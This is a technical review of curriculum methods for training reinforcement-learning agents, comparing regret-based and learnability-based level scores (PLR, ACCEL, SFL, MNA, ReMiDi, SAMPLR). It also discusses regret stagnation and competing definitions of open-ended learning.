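To check that the gains came from the score, Rutherford and colleagues replaced MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL, and both improved. They also tried a cruder score that gave equal weight to every level the student solved sometimes but not always. It did worse than learnability but beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out levels that the student always or never solves.

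### When the teacher knows the regret

The most informative comparison for minimax regret was a method called Perfect Regret. It follows the same procedure as SFL but draws only solvable levels and scores them by the student's failure rate, 1−p. This score equals the true regret when the only reward is 1 for success. JaxNav also gives small rewards and penalties along the way, so there the score is a close approximation. In single-robot JaxNav, Perfect Regret was the only method to match SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones.

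This suggests that the theory may be sound while the methods used in practice optimise something else. The poor results of PLR with MaxMC in JaxNav are not good evidence against regret as an objective, because Perfect Regret, a teacher with nearly exact regret, did well there. However, Perfect Regret had information that the other methods lacked, since someone had checked in advance that each level was solvable. Without that check, the same score performed badly, because an unsolvable level has a failure rate of 100% and so gets the highest score.

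Other evidence is mixed. One score was close to true regret, except that it gave zero to levels with no successes. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. Monette and colleagues found that replacing MaxMC with exact regret did not improve PLR's performance in mazes, although exact regret worked very well there in their own method, NCC. Accurate regret may help only when the teacher also uses it well.

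The quadruped comparison by Gilewicz and colleagues also supports this. On one of the robots, SFL beat robust PLR on each of five measures, but ACCEL did slightly better with its usual score than with learnability. How a method finds its levels seems to affect which score works best for it.

### Better estimates of regret

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) tried to improve PVL in *TRACED*. They split regret at a single step into the error in the estimated best value, the gap in immediate reward, and the gap in future value. They argue that PVL covers only the first. Their method trains a second network to predict what the student will observe next, and adds its average error to PVL. It also gives higher priority to levels that, when practised, seem to reduce the scores of other levels. After 10,000 updates in the mazes, the students' average solve rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative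 terms, and training took 6% longer.

Cho and colleagues prove that the prediction error is an upper bound on the part of the future-value gap that comes from misjudging how the environment behaves. But this bound can be much too high. If a student already follows the best route through a level whose scenery is hard to predict, its regret is zero even though the added term is large.

Mead and colleagues start from a lower bound. Suppose a student begins a maze with a predicted return of 0.3, reaches a corridor where it predicts 0.8, then takes a wrong turn and fails. A better policy could have followed the same route to the corridor and continued as this student usually does from there, for an expected return of 0.8. The student's regret is therefore at least 0.5, although the run itself earned nothing. In general,

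$$\text{Regret}\;\ge\;\max_t\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big)-V(s_0).$$

The bound holds only if the same actions always have the same results and V is exactly right. Mead and colleagues' score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), averages shortfalls of this kind over the run. If V is too optimistic, an unsolvable level can look promising, so they set the score to zero on any level the student has never solved. MNA therefore has the same blind spot as MaxMC, and level 2 in the example would still score zero.

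They combined MNA with a new kind of teacher, DEGen, which builds a maze while the student explores it. Whenever new squares come into the student's view, the teacher decides what they contain, and it gets a reward after each choice. This makes it easier for DEGen than for PAIRED's teacher to learn which choices mattered. The table gives average solve rates on hand-designed tests, with eight runs per method. The key mazes are the ones with a locked door. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the student has to push boxes onto marked squares.

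| Method | Score | Mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR | PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR | MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | **0.51** |
| ACCEL | MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen | MNA | **0.96** | **0.93** | 0.49 |

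In the key mazes, changing only the score raised PLR's result from 0.03 to 0.84. With PVL or MaxMC as the score, PLR did much worse than training on random levels (domain randomisation), so a bad score can be worse than none. When DEGen's teacher trained on PVL or MaxMC, its students also generally did worse than with domain randomisation, perhaps because a trained teacher exploits a score's faults more fully than a selection rule does.

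DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the maze. When students trained on key mazes of 21 by 21 squares and all three methods used MNA, DEGen reached 0.80, PLR 0.43 and ACCEL 0.31. DEGen also took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, and the methods had the same number of student updates, not the same computing time.

These results are only indirect evidence of how closely MNA matched true regret on each level, because they measure how well the students did. In Sokoban, ACCEL did far better with MaxMC than with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that most solvable random Sokoban levels are already hard, so a score that favours hard levels is less useful. For the same reason, a more accurate estimate of regret could give a worse curriculum.

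Estimating regret accurately remains an open problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge because it can lead the teacher to choose levels where the student fails only by chance.

### Are the scores functions of the policy?

The minimax argument still holds approximately if the score is close to regret. If the score is within ε of the true regret for every policy and level, then a policy that minimises its largest score has a largest regret within 2ε of the minimum, because the score can be off by ε for that policy and by another ε for the policy with the smallest largest regret. But on level 2, regret is 1 and the scores are zero or below, so ε must be at least 1. Returns span a range of only 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

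PVL and MaxMC also can't define a fixed meta-objective, because they depend on more than the student's policy and the level. Two students could behave identically on every level and still get different scores, because their value functions differ or because one of them once got a higher return by chance. A student's MaxMC score can even fall to zero with no change in behaviour, if its value function starts to predict its best past return in every state.

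Several newer scores also depend on the learning algorithm or on other levels. *PACE* scores a level by making a trial update and then discarding it, so the score depends on the learning algorithm. The priority that Cho and colleagues give a level depends on which other levels the student replayed next. Monette and colleagues extended learnability to graded returns by multiplying the spread of returns on a level by a factor that is highest when the level's average return is close to the average for the whole buffer. Replacing the other levels in the buffer would therefore change a level's score.

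Ordinary learnability is different, because p depends only on the policy and the level. But the game it defines is not zero-sum, since the teacher and the student both gain as the student improves, until the student solves the level half the time. Beyond that point, the student's further gains are losses for the teacher.

The equilibrium guarantee then fails. If, in the four-level example, the student has mastered levels 3 and 4 but never solves level 2, learnability is zero on every level. The teacher gains nothing by switching and may keep setting levels 3 and 4, where the student can't improve. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the student's largest regret is 1, on level 2. A teacher rewarded for true regret would switch to that level.

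### Does each score define an objective of its own?

A defender of fixed objectives could reply that these methods still follow fixed rules, just not minimax regret. This is right as a description of the teacher. PLR's score for each level would predict its replays far better than the true regret would, so the score does well on the prediction test.

The rule is harder to turn into an objective for the whole process. Minimising the largest learnability would be a strange aim, because a student that fails every level achieves it as fully as one that solves them all. The same is true of PVL and MaxMC when the predictions are correct. The student's return on the levels the teacher picks is no better as an objective. A learnability teacher prioritises levels that the student solves about half the time, so the return stays near 0.5 however good the student becomes. The average success rate on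 SFL's selected levels was 0.59.

Learnability makes more sense as a measure of how fast the student can improve. Suppose a student's success rate on a level follows the usual S-shaped logistic curve as some underlying skill x increases. Then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dx}=p(1-p),$$

so a small gain in skill raises success most where p is one half, and hardly at all where p is near 0 or 1. Rutherford and colleagues cite a related result by Tzannetos and colleagues. In two simple settings, choosing the task with the highest learnability at each step gives the greatest expected improvement in the student's training objective. The objective in that work was average performance over a fixed pool of tasks, which is Laplace's rule.

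Learnability can therefore guide training towards an objective that it doesn't define. This may be why learnability is now also used for tasks where regret is especially hard to estimate. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a viable alternative to estimating regret in simulated driving, where most reward comes from rare events such as arriving or crashing.

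A score that doesn't measure regret can also add up to a fixed objective. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) reward their teacher mainly for the student's progress on a set of evaluation levels chosen before training. Suppose the student's total score on these levels goes from 0.4 to 0.9 and then to 1.6. The teacher's rewards for this progress are 0.5 and 0.7, which sum to 1.2, the final total minus the initial one. Without discounting, a teacher that maximised this sum would maximise the student's final performance on those levels, which is a fixed function of the student's policy.

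Li and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward when progress is uneven across the evaluation levels. Two training runs that end with the same student can then give the teacher different total rewards, so the total no longer depends only on the final policy.

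## What happens to the curriculum when minimax regret is reached?

A regret-based curriculum that fully achieved its objective would stop developing, because the distribution of levels stops changing at a Nash equilibrium. The teacher can still draw mazes that the student has never seen, but no new kinds of maze appear. How much this matters depends on whether the student still has something to learn.

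### When one policy is best on every level

If some policy earns the best possible return on every level, then the smallest possible value of F, the student's largest regret over all levels, is zero. A student that reaches zero can't improve on any level, so no curriculum drawn from the same level space can raise its return further.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with a game of six one-step levels. The student chooses between two actions. One earns a reward of 0.1, 0.7 or 1, depending on the level, and the other loses the same amount. Each level shows a different symbol, so the student can learn the right action for each. With a teacher that maximised exact regret, the student's regret fell to zero on all six levels.

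### Two mazes that look the same

The outcome differs when the student can't tell which level it is in. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right. The student can't see the goal. It earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

If the student goes left with probability q, its return is 2q − 1 when the goal is on the left, so its regret there is 2(1 − q). When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 1. This regret is irreducible because the student cannot learn where the goal is through practice.

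If the level space also includes ordinary mazes, with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, even for a student that never solves one. The table compares three students.

| Student | Regret on the two T-mazes | Largest regret on ordinary mazes | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-mazes and never solves an ordinary maze | 1 and 1 | 0.9 | **1** |
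| Guesses in T-mazes and is perfect in ordinary mazes | 1 and 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Always goes left in T-mazes and is perfect in ordinary mazes | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 |

F is the same for the first two students, although one of them is far more capable. At equilibrium, an exact teacher sets each of the two T-mazes half the time and never sets an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A student can then end up with any of many minimax regret policies, depending on chance and how its training began.

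In this example the student may need no training to reach the minimum, because an untrained student that goes left and right equally often already has an F of 1, the lowest possible. The curriculum then passes all three of the earlier tests. It stays at a minimum of F, it returns there if something disturbs the student's guessing, and regret correctly predicts that every level will be a T-maze. A process can therefore have a fixed objective and achieve it while teaching the student almost nothing.

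Stagnation also weakens the guarantee that a minimax regret student will pursue the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to students that can't see the whole level by adding an error term called the irreducible regret gap. This is the smallest possible F minus the lowest average regret any policy could achieve on the levels used after training. If those levels are all ordinary mazes and one policy is perfect on them, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the student's return is within 1 of the best, so it guarantees nothing when the best return is 0.9.

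Bad luck within a level doesn't necessarily cause irreducible regret. Monette and colleagues give the example of a level with returns between 0 and 1 where the student can't earn more than 0.7, so its regret never falls below 0.3. This is correct only if some other policy could earn 1 there. If chance events limited every policy to 0.7, the best possible return would be 0.7, and a student that earned it would have zero regret. But if the designer counts the random seed as part of the level, a policy tailored to that seed can exploit events that the student can't foresee, and the same bad luck becomes irreducible regret.

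### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to keep what the student has learned on the worst levels, remove those levels from the game, and minimise the largest regret on the rest:

1. Train the student and teacher until they reach a minimax regret equilibrium.
2. Find every situation that the student can encounter on the levels the teacher is using, and freeze the student's behaviour there. A situation here means everything the student has observed and done so far in the episode.
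3. Remove those levels from the teacher's choices.
4. Solve the game again, letting the student change its behaviour only in other situations.
5. Repeat until the teacher has used every level.

In the T-maze example, the first round leaves the student guessing between left and right. The second round removes the T-mazes, leaving ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9. The teacher sets these mazes and the student learns to solve them. This training doesn't affect how the student behaves in a T-maze, because the two kinds of maze look different.

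Beukman and colleagues call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy. Their refinement theorem guarantees that in each round the policy still has the smallest possible F, its regret on levels from earlier rounds doesn't change, and its largest regret on the remaining levels doesn't increase.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining regret will fall, because the new policy is the best only among those that keep the frozen behaviour. Suppose an ordinary maze begins with a junction that looks exactly like the one in the T-mazes. The student must keep guessing there, even if a particular turn would be better in the ordinary maze.

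Letting the student apply minimax regret afresh in every situation can fail. Beukman and colleagues show why with a bet on whether the current level is A or B. The student wins $100 if it bets correctly and loses $100 if it doesn't. Before betting, it sees a signal that is right 99% of the time. If it follows the signal, its expected return is $98 on either level, so its regret is only $2.

But if the student treats the moment after the signal as a new game in which it knows nothing about the level, it could be in A or B, and the minimax regret policy is to toss a coin. Its regret in the original game then rises to $100, because it ignores a signal that is nearly always right. Freezing behaviour from earlier rounds prevents this.

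An ordinary Nash equilibrium can include foolish behaviour in situations that never arise at that equilibrium. The remedy resembles the stricter equilibria that game theorists have proposed to exclude such behaviour. Beukman and colleagues prove that, in every situation their policy can reach, it acts as if it held some set of beliefs about the level, updated them by Bayes' rule and acted optimally given them.

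### What the extra rounds changed

The practical version of this method is ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). It runs robust PLR with one buffer for a fixed number of updates, then starts another buffer that excludes levels the student can't distinguish from earlier ones. A single network learns throughout, but it trains only on the parts of an episode that could not have occurred on the earlier levels. This only approximates the theory, because ReMiDi doesn't check whether a round has reached equilibrium, and the network could forget what it learned in earlier rounds.

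Beukman and colleagues first returned to the six-level game and gave pairs of levels the same symbol. The two levels in each pair have opposite correct actions. In one pair, both levels have stakes of 1, so the largest regret can't fall below 1. In each of the other two pairs, one level has stakes of 0.7 and the other 0.1. The best policy there takes the action that suits the 0.7 level seven times in eight, for a regret of 0.175 on both levels. The standard teacher soon set only the two levels with stakes of 1, and the student never reached its lowest possible regret on the other pairs. With the extra rounds, the student reached its lowest possible regret on every pair.

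The next test mixed T-mazes and ordinary mazes in equal numbers. Robust PLR, using exact regret as its score, trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its students did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi began with T-mazes, then moved on to ordinary mazes, and its students did better. The T-mazes had random borders, so each one in the buffer looked different, although they all played identically. Judged by the number of distinct levels, the stagnant curriculum would have appeared to be still producing new tasks.

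In a third test, half of the mazes blanked out everything the student could see. Robust PLR again chose these mazes almost exclusively, but its students still solved many of the ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi did better, but Robust PLR's result suggests that practice on levels with irreducible regret can sometimes teach useful skills.

The clearest case is a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the student sees which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest the correct lever is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. A student that guesses on a hidden level has an average return of about −9.7, so its regret is about 19.7. On a level where the correct lever is visible, regret can't exceed 2.

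Students trained with robust PLR and students trained with ReMiDi both satisfied minimax regret. Both groups found the hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students always pulled the correct lever, while robust PLR's students failed because they had hardly ever practised such levels.

The last test used simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator. On some levels the robot had to walk forward while the teacher altered the strength of its movements. On others it had to guess an arbitrary action, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows returns for walking without interference, averaged over ten runs. The minimax teacher here is robust PLR with low return as its score.

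| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Minimax teacher | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | **257** | **321** | **193** | **344** |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues built all the settings with irreducible regret to show the problem. In the lever game and the robot tasks, the largest rewards are on levels where the student can only guess. The results are good evidence that accurate regret can make a curriculum stagnate and that extra rounds can end the stagnation. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in tasks designed for other purposes.

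### How often does stagnation happen?

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on all of a benchmark's levels. Another is that the usual scores only approximate regret, so a teacher may not find the levels where true regret is highest. Beukman and colleagues expect the problem to grow as these scores become more accurate and tasks become more complex.

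Rutherford and colleagues cite stagnation as a reason to select levels by learnability, p(1 − p), instead. This would help with the levers. A student that guesses correctly once in 64 attempts has a learnability of only 0.015 on the hidden levels, so the teacher would select visible levels that the student solves some of the time.

But selecting levels by learnability would not help with the T-mazes. The student succeeds in them half the time however long it practises, so their learnability stays at 0.25, the maximum. A teacher that selected only for learnability could keep setting T-mazes indefinitely. Training partly on unselected levels, as Sampling for Learnability does by default, would at least give the student some practice on ordinary mazes.

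A practical drawback of ReMiDi is that it has to determine whether a situation could have arisen on earlier levels. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their environments, and they suggest that a learned model could estimate it elsewhere. In environments with chance events, another option is to make the random seed part of the level, but this could create more of the irreducible regret that ReMiDi is meant to deal with.

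### When the curriculum distorts beliefs about hidden facts

A curriculum can also mislead a student about how common something is, a problem that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their example, a self-driving car can't see ice on the road in advance. If the teacher sets icy roads often because they are difficult, the car may learn to drive slowly in all weather.

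Extra practice on rare levels did no such harm in the cheese mazes, because the mouse could see where the cheese was. Jiang and colleagues show that a change in frequencies alters the best policy only when the student can't work out the relevant facts from what it has observed. (They assume that the curriculum still includes every level that could occur in use.)

In their first experiment, the student walks through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The correct fruit is hidden. It is the apple on 70% of levels, for a reward of 3, and the banana on the rest, for a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is better, because it earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, while always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

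A minimax regret student instead chooses the apple about 23% of the time, whatever the true frequencies are. If it chooses the apple with probability a, its regret is 3(1 − a) when the apple is correct and 10a when the banana is. Its maximum regret is lowest when these are equal, which happens at a = 3/13. When the apple is correct on 70% of levels, this strategy loses little, averaging 2.8. At 90%, it averages only 1.4, compared with 2.7 for always choosing the apple.

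In practice, robust PLR did not settle on this mixture. Its teacher kept changing which fruit was more often correct, and its students did worse than those trained with domain randomisation. Jiang and colleagues fixed this by letting the teacher choose the rooms but drawing the correct fruit at its true frequency. Students then learned to choose the banana and could get through more rooms.

This simple remedy prevents the teacher from giving extra practice on rare conditions such as ice. SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the teacher choose such levels but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step, it calculates how likely each hidden fact is, given the true frequencies and what the student has observed so far. It draws a possible state of the world from these probabilities, simulates the student's action there, and trains the student on the result. A student on a very icy road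 therefore practises recovering from skids, but the consequences of its next action reflect how much ice it should expect.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on the Formula One tracks with invisible ice. Under realistic conditions, about 6% of the track was icy on average. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Icy share of the track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, ice at true frequency | SAMPLR |
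|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | **618** | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | **393** |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | **195** |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | **−1** |

SAMPLR matched the simpler remedy in realistic conditions and did clearly better on very icy tracks. Robust PLR did worst throughout. Its teacher set less ice than domain randomisation did, probably because returns, and therefore regret, are higher on clear tracks. This distorted the frequency of ice in the opposite direction from the self-driving example, so overly cautious drivers don't explain the poor results.

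SAMPLR needs the true frequencies of the hidden facts and a simulator that can return to any given state. Minimax regret was originally used because the designer was completely ignorant about the levels, but a designer who knows these frequencies is not. The objective is still fixed before training, but it now depends on the frequencies as well as on the level space and the reward.

In principle, the correction could also remove the irreducible regret in the T-mazes. If the goal is on each side half the time, every policy has an expected return of zero, so regret measured against this expected return would be zero. But Beukman and colleagues point out that SAMPLR's theory assumes the curriculum includes every level that can occur in use. A teacher that puts all its probability on T-mazes violates this assumption.

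### Is a sequence of games one objective or many?

ReMiDi minimises the largest regret over a different set of levels in each round. These separate objectives could form a single ranking of policies under leximinimax regret, a stricter rule that Beukman and colleagues hope to approach. This rule sorts each policy's regrets from largest to smallest, then compares two policies at the first position where their regrets differ. The policy with the lower regret there ranks higher. With one ordinary maze, the first two students in the earlier table have the lists (1, 1, 0.9) and (1, 1, 0), so the second student ranks higher.

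Like F, this list depends only on the student's policy, so it is a fixed meta-objective, except that its value is a list instead of a number.

That exception can't always be removed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that rankings with strict priorities generally can't be expressed as a single number. Under leximinimax regret, no improvement on ordinary mazes could make up for even a tiny increase in the largest regret on the T-mazes, whereas a single number would normally allow some trade-off between the two. If there were finitely many policies, the designer could number them from worst to best, but this doesn't work in general when students can mix policies in any proportion.

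A single number can still come close. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, compare two ways to find the best list. One solves an ordered series of problems, much as ReMiDi does. The other minimises a single sum of exponentials, which for regrets is

$$\sum_i \exp(\text{regret}_i/\alpha).$$

As α approaches zero, the solution approaches the best list if the set of achievable regrets has a suitable shape. Mixtures of finitely many policies on finitely many levels meet this condition, but neural networks may not.

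The entropy bonus of Monette and colleagues leads the student to minimise this same sum, apart from the minimum share for each level. Their smoothed version of F therefore already gives some weight to levels below the maximum. Suppose the teacher's list contains the two T-mazes and one ordinary maze, and α is 0.1. The ordinary maze gets 16% of the practice when its regret is 0.9, but only 0.3% once its regret has fallen to 0.5. A smaller α would follow the strict ranking more closely and give the ordinary maze even less practice. Beukman and colleagues similarly expect entropy bonuses in general to help without removing the inefficiency.

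Unlike leximinimax regret, the ranking that ReMiDi follows depends on what the student does in the first round. Suppose the T-mazes also offer a third action, waiting, which earns 0. A student that always waits has a regret of 1 on both T-mazes, the same as one that guesses. Now add a third maze that looks identical but pays 0.5 for going either way and 0 for waiting. Waiting has a regret of 0.5 in this maze, and guessing has a regret of 0. Leximinimax regret therefore prefers guessing, but ReMiDi could freeze either behaviour in the first round and would then have to keep it.

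Even so, the designer sets the rule for every round before training starts. The teacher can't add a level from outside Θ or change what counts as success. Each round also removes at least one level, so a finite level space allows at most as many rounds as there are levels. For the mazes that limit is more than 10^47, which no real run would reach, and Beukman and colleagues used only four rounds. The curriculum could keep moving to new kinds of maze for a very long time, but it would be working through an ordered list of fixed aims, so ReMiDi is a longer optimisation process rather than an open-ended one.

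## Do these methods meet the definitions of open-ended learning?

A process can work through a fixed list of aims, as ReMiDi does, and still keep surprising an observer. Whether that makes it open-ended depends on the definition, and for a long time most researchers used the term without defining it. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) count more than 200 machine learning papers that used the term in 2022 alone and very few that tried to define it.

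### New to whom, and for how long?

Sigaud and colleagues reduce open-endedness to one property. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, the process generates a token that is new to that observer at some later time. Tokens can be levels, goals, behaviours or anything else.

The observer can be a person or a program, and decides how different a token must be to count as new. The wait between new tokens can be any length, but another must always follow, so an open-ended process must generate infinitely many distinct tokens over an infinite horizon. A process with a finite number of possible tokens therefore does not meet the definition, although Sigaud and colleagues accept that a large finite number may be enough for an agent with a limited lifetime.

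Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, require more. (Dennis also led the work on PAIRED.) In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artefacts, and an observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict a later one, number T. The observer's error is ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable:

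$$\text{Novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \ \mathbb E[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \ \mathbb E[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artefact that is harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artefact easier to predict.

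The errors are averaged over chance, so randomness alone doesn't count as novelty. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television showing static. Once the observer has learned how the static is distributed, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the observer may stay surprised, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. Sigaud and colleagues' definition has no such condition, and an observer who counted every pattern of static as new could call the television open-ended.

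Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose how to measure error, and so which features matter, but the observer must choose without knowing the system. They call a system finitely open-ended with horizon τ if it meets both conditions up to time τ. Someone must also decide what the artefacts are, such as the mazes or the student's solutions, because a curriculum might run out of new kinds of maze while the student is still finding new ways to solve them.

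### A program that converges and still qualifies

Neither definition mentions objectives. Flint's program for finding the square root of two shows how little they exclude. Suppose it starts at 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise (x² − 2)² with a step size of 0.05. Its first five estimates are 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410. With exact arithmetic, each estimate is closer to √2 than the last, but none reaches it, so the program generates infinitely many distinct tokens.

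Now suppose an observer always predicts that later estimates will equal the last one seen. The table gives the observer's errors.

| Estimates seen so far | Error on the third | Error on the fourth | Error on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.193 | 0.210 |
| 3 | – | 0.059 | 0.075 |

The errors grow along each row, which meets the novelty condition, and shrink down each column, which meets the learnability condition. Both patterns continue forever. A program that minimises one function written in advance and converges is therefore open-ended for this observer under both definitions.

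A better observer would work out that the estimates converge on √2 and predict √2 every time. Later estimates would then be easier to predict than earlier ones, so the sequence would no longer count as novel. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all observers who predict well enough, judged against an idealised method called Solomonoff induction, would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues mention the similar case of a robot that sets itself ever higher speeds that converge on its top speed. They say more demanding observers could require tokens to be substantially new.

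So "does it optimise a fixed function?" and "is it open-ended?" are separate questions, and a process can combine the answers in four ways:

| | Open-ended | Not open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| **One fixed objective** | AlphaGo, as expert players see it (contested) | A program that stops changing once it passes a Turing test |
| **No single fixed objective** | POET, for a limited time (contested) | Self-play that cycles through rock, paper and scissors |

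Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The artefacts are the successive policies it produced in training. Its moves surprised experts, who could improve by studying them but still lost to later policies. But an observer who already knew the perfect strategy, and judged each policy by its results against that strategy, would find nothing new. An average player would eventually stop learning from the games. It is also debatable whether AlphaGo follows one objective. Its reward for winning never changes, but in self-play each update responds to the current opponent.

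POET is contested in both respects. The 2019 version may have an implicit objective, which is to cover a bounded space of terrains evenly, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its students can solve every possible terrain. The cases in the right-hand column are less controversial. Hughes and colleagues point out that a program designed to pass for a person in conversation need not produce anything new after it succeeds, and the rock–paper–scissors player only repeats itself.

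Open-endedness also doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case. Hughes and colleagues note that other researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. A student could keep developing in ways that surprise an expert while its largest regret, F, stayed high.

### A huge number of mazes, but only 168 route lengths

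With up to 50 walls on 169 free tiles, the number of possible wall layouts in PAIRED's mazes is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{50}\binom{169}{k}\approx 4\times10^{43}.$$

Counting the choice of start and goal, there are more than 10^47 possible mazes. This number is finite, so no method that generates these mazes, including PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL, can be open-ended by Sigaud and colleagues' definition.

The limit on the number of PAIRED levels has no practical effect if the observer counts every layout as new. But an observer who cares only about the length of the shortest route to the goal would see at most 168 different lengths, because there are only 169 tiles.

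This makes it hard to test for open-endedness by counting. Sigaud and colleagues suggest measuring how fast an agent discovers or masters new goals and extrapolating. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps growing, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off. Domain randomisation would pass this test if every new maze counted as a new goal, because nearly every maze it draws is new, so the total rises in a straight line for as long as anyone could run it. Yet its level space is finite, and it draws from the same distribution throughout.

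Hughes and colleagues' definition deals with this case better. An observer who knows the distribution has nothing more to learn from random mazes, just as with television static. PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL have a stronger claim to being open-ended, because the mix of levels they set changes as the student improves. While the routes are getting longer, an observer who had seen only the early mazes would find the later ones increasingly hard to predict, and one who had seen more recent mazes would do better. ACCEL probably has the best claim to learnability, because its edits are small. Hughes and colleagues make the same argument for POET, whose small mutations make a terrain's ancestors a good guide to its features.

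At best, this makes the three methods finitely open-ended, because the novelty would end at equilibrium. Real curricula would probably also break the strict form of the learnability condition, which requires that a longer history never make any prediction worse. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding and suggest a version in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse.

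### What runs out first?

A curriculum could stop producing anything new long before it runs out of levels. The student might master everything in the level space, its network might stop learning, or the teacher's scores might no longer show which levels are useful.

The problem for PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav was that they scored levels badly. The original POET seems to have been limited by its set of obstacles. But the main experiments with PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL tracked returns and the difficulty of the levels, not how long new kinds of level kept appearing. The best evidence on long runs comes from two much larger projects at DeepMind.

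In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a simulated 3D world. A player earns reward while a condition holds, such as a purple sphere being near a black pyramid. The physics, the types of object and the list of about 200 basic conditions are fixed, but the conditions combine into more than 10^37 two-player games, and a world of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10^16 layouts.

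The teacher in XLand accepted a task if the student seldom scored highly on it but reliably beat a player that acted at random, and if the random player did badly. It didn't estimate regret. This test is closer to POET's filter, except that the thresholds also evolved during training. Training ran for five generations. In each one, new networks began by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of other players.

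The team tested the agent on a fixed set of 11,746 tasks. Between the second generation and the last, the share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward rose from 91% to 95%, and the remaining 5% were impossible even for people. The agent improved more on the tasks it was worst at. Its 10th-percentile score, measured relative to a reference, rose from 23% to 82%. This is good evidence of growing competence, but a fixed test can't show whether training would have kept producing new abilities.

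One of their comparisons helps to explain why progress slows. The team kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, and the fifth overtook it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the fifth also had one more opponent to practise against. But both generations had the same worlds and games available, so the fourth can't have fallen behind because it had run out of them.

The successor project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), gives a cleaner result. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA to work out the rules of unfamiliar XLand tasks by trial and error. They took a snapshot of one network after 25 billion steps and trained a new network of the same size, at first by having it imitate the snapshot. The new network went on to do much better than the original, even when the team added the original's experience to the new network's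 total. Because the two networks had equal capacity, something the original had learned early on was apparently limiting its progress.

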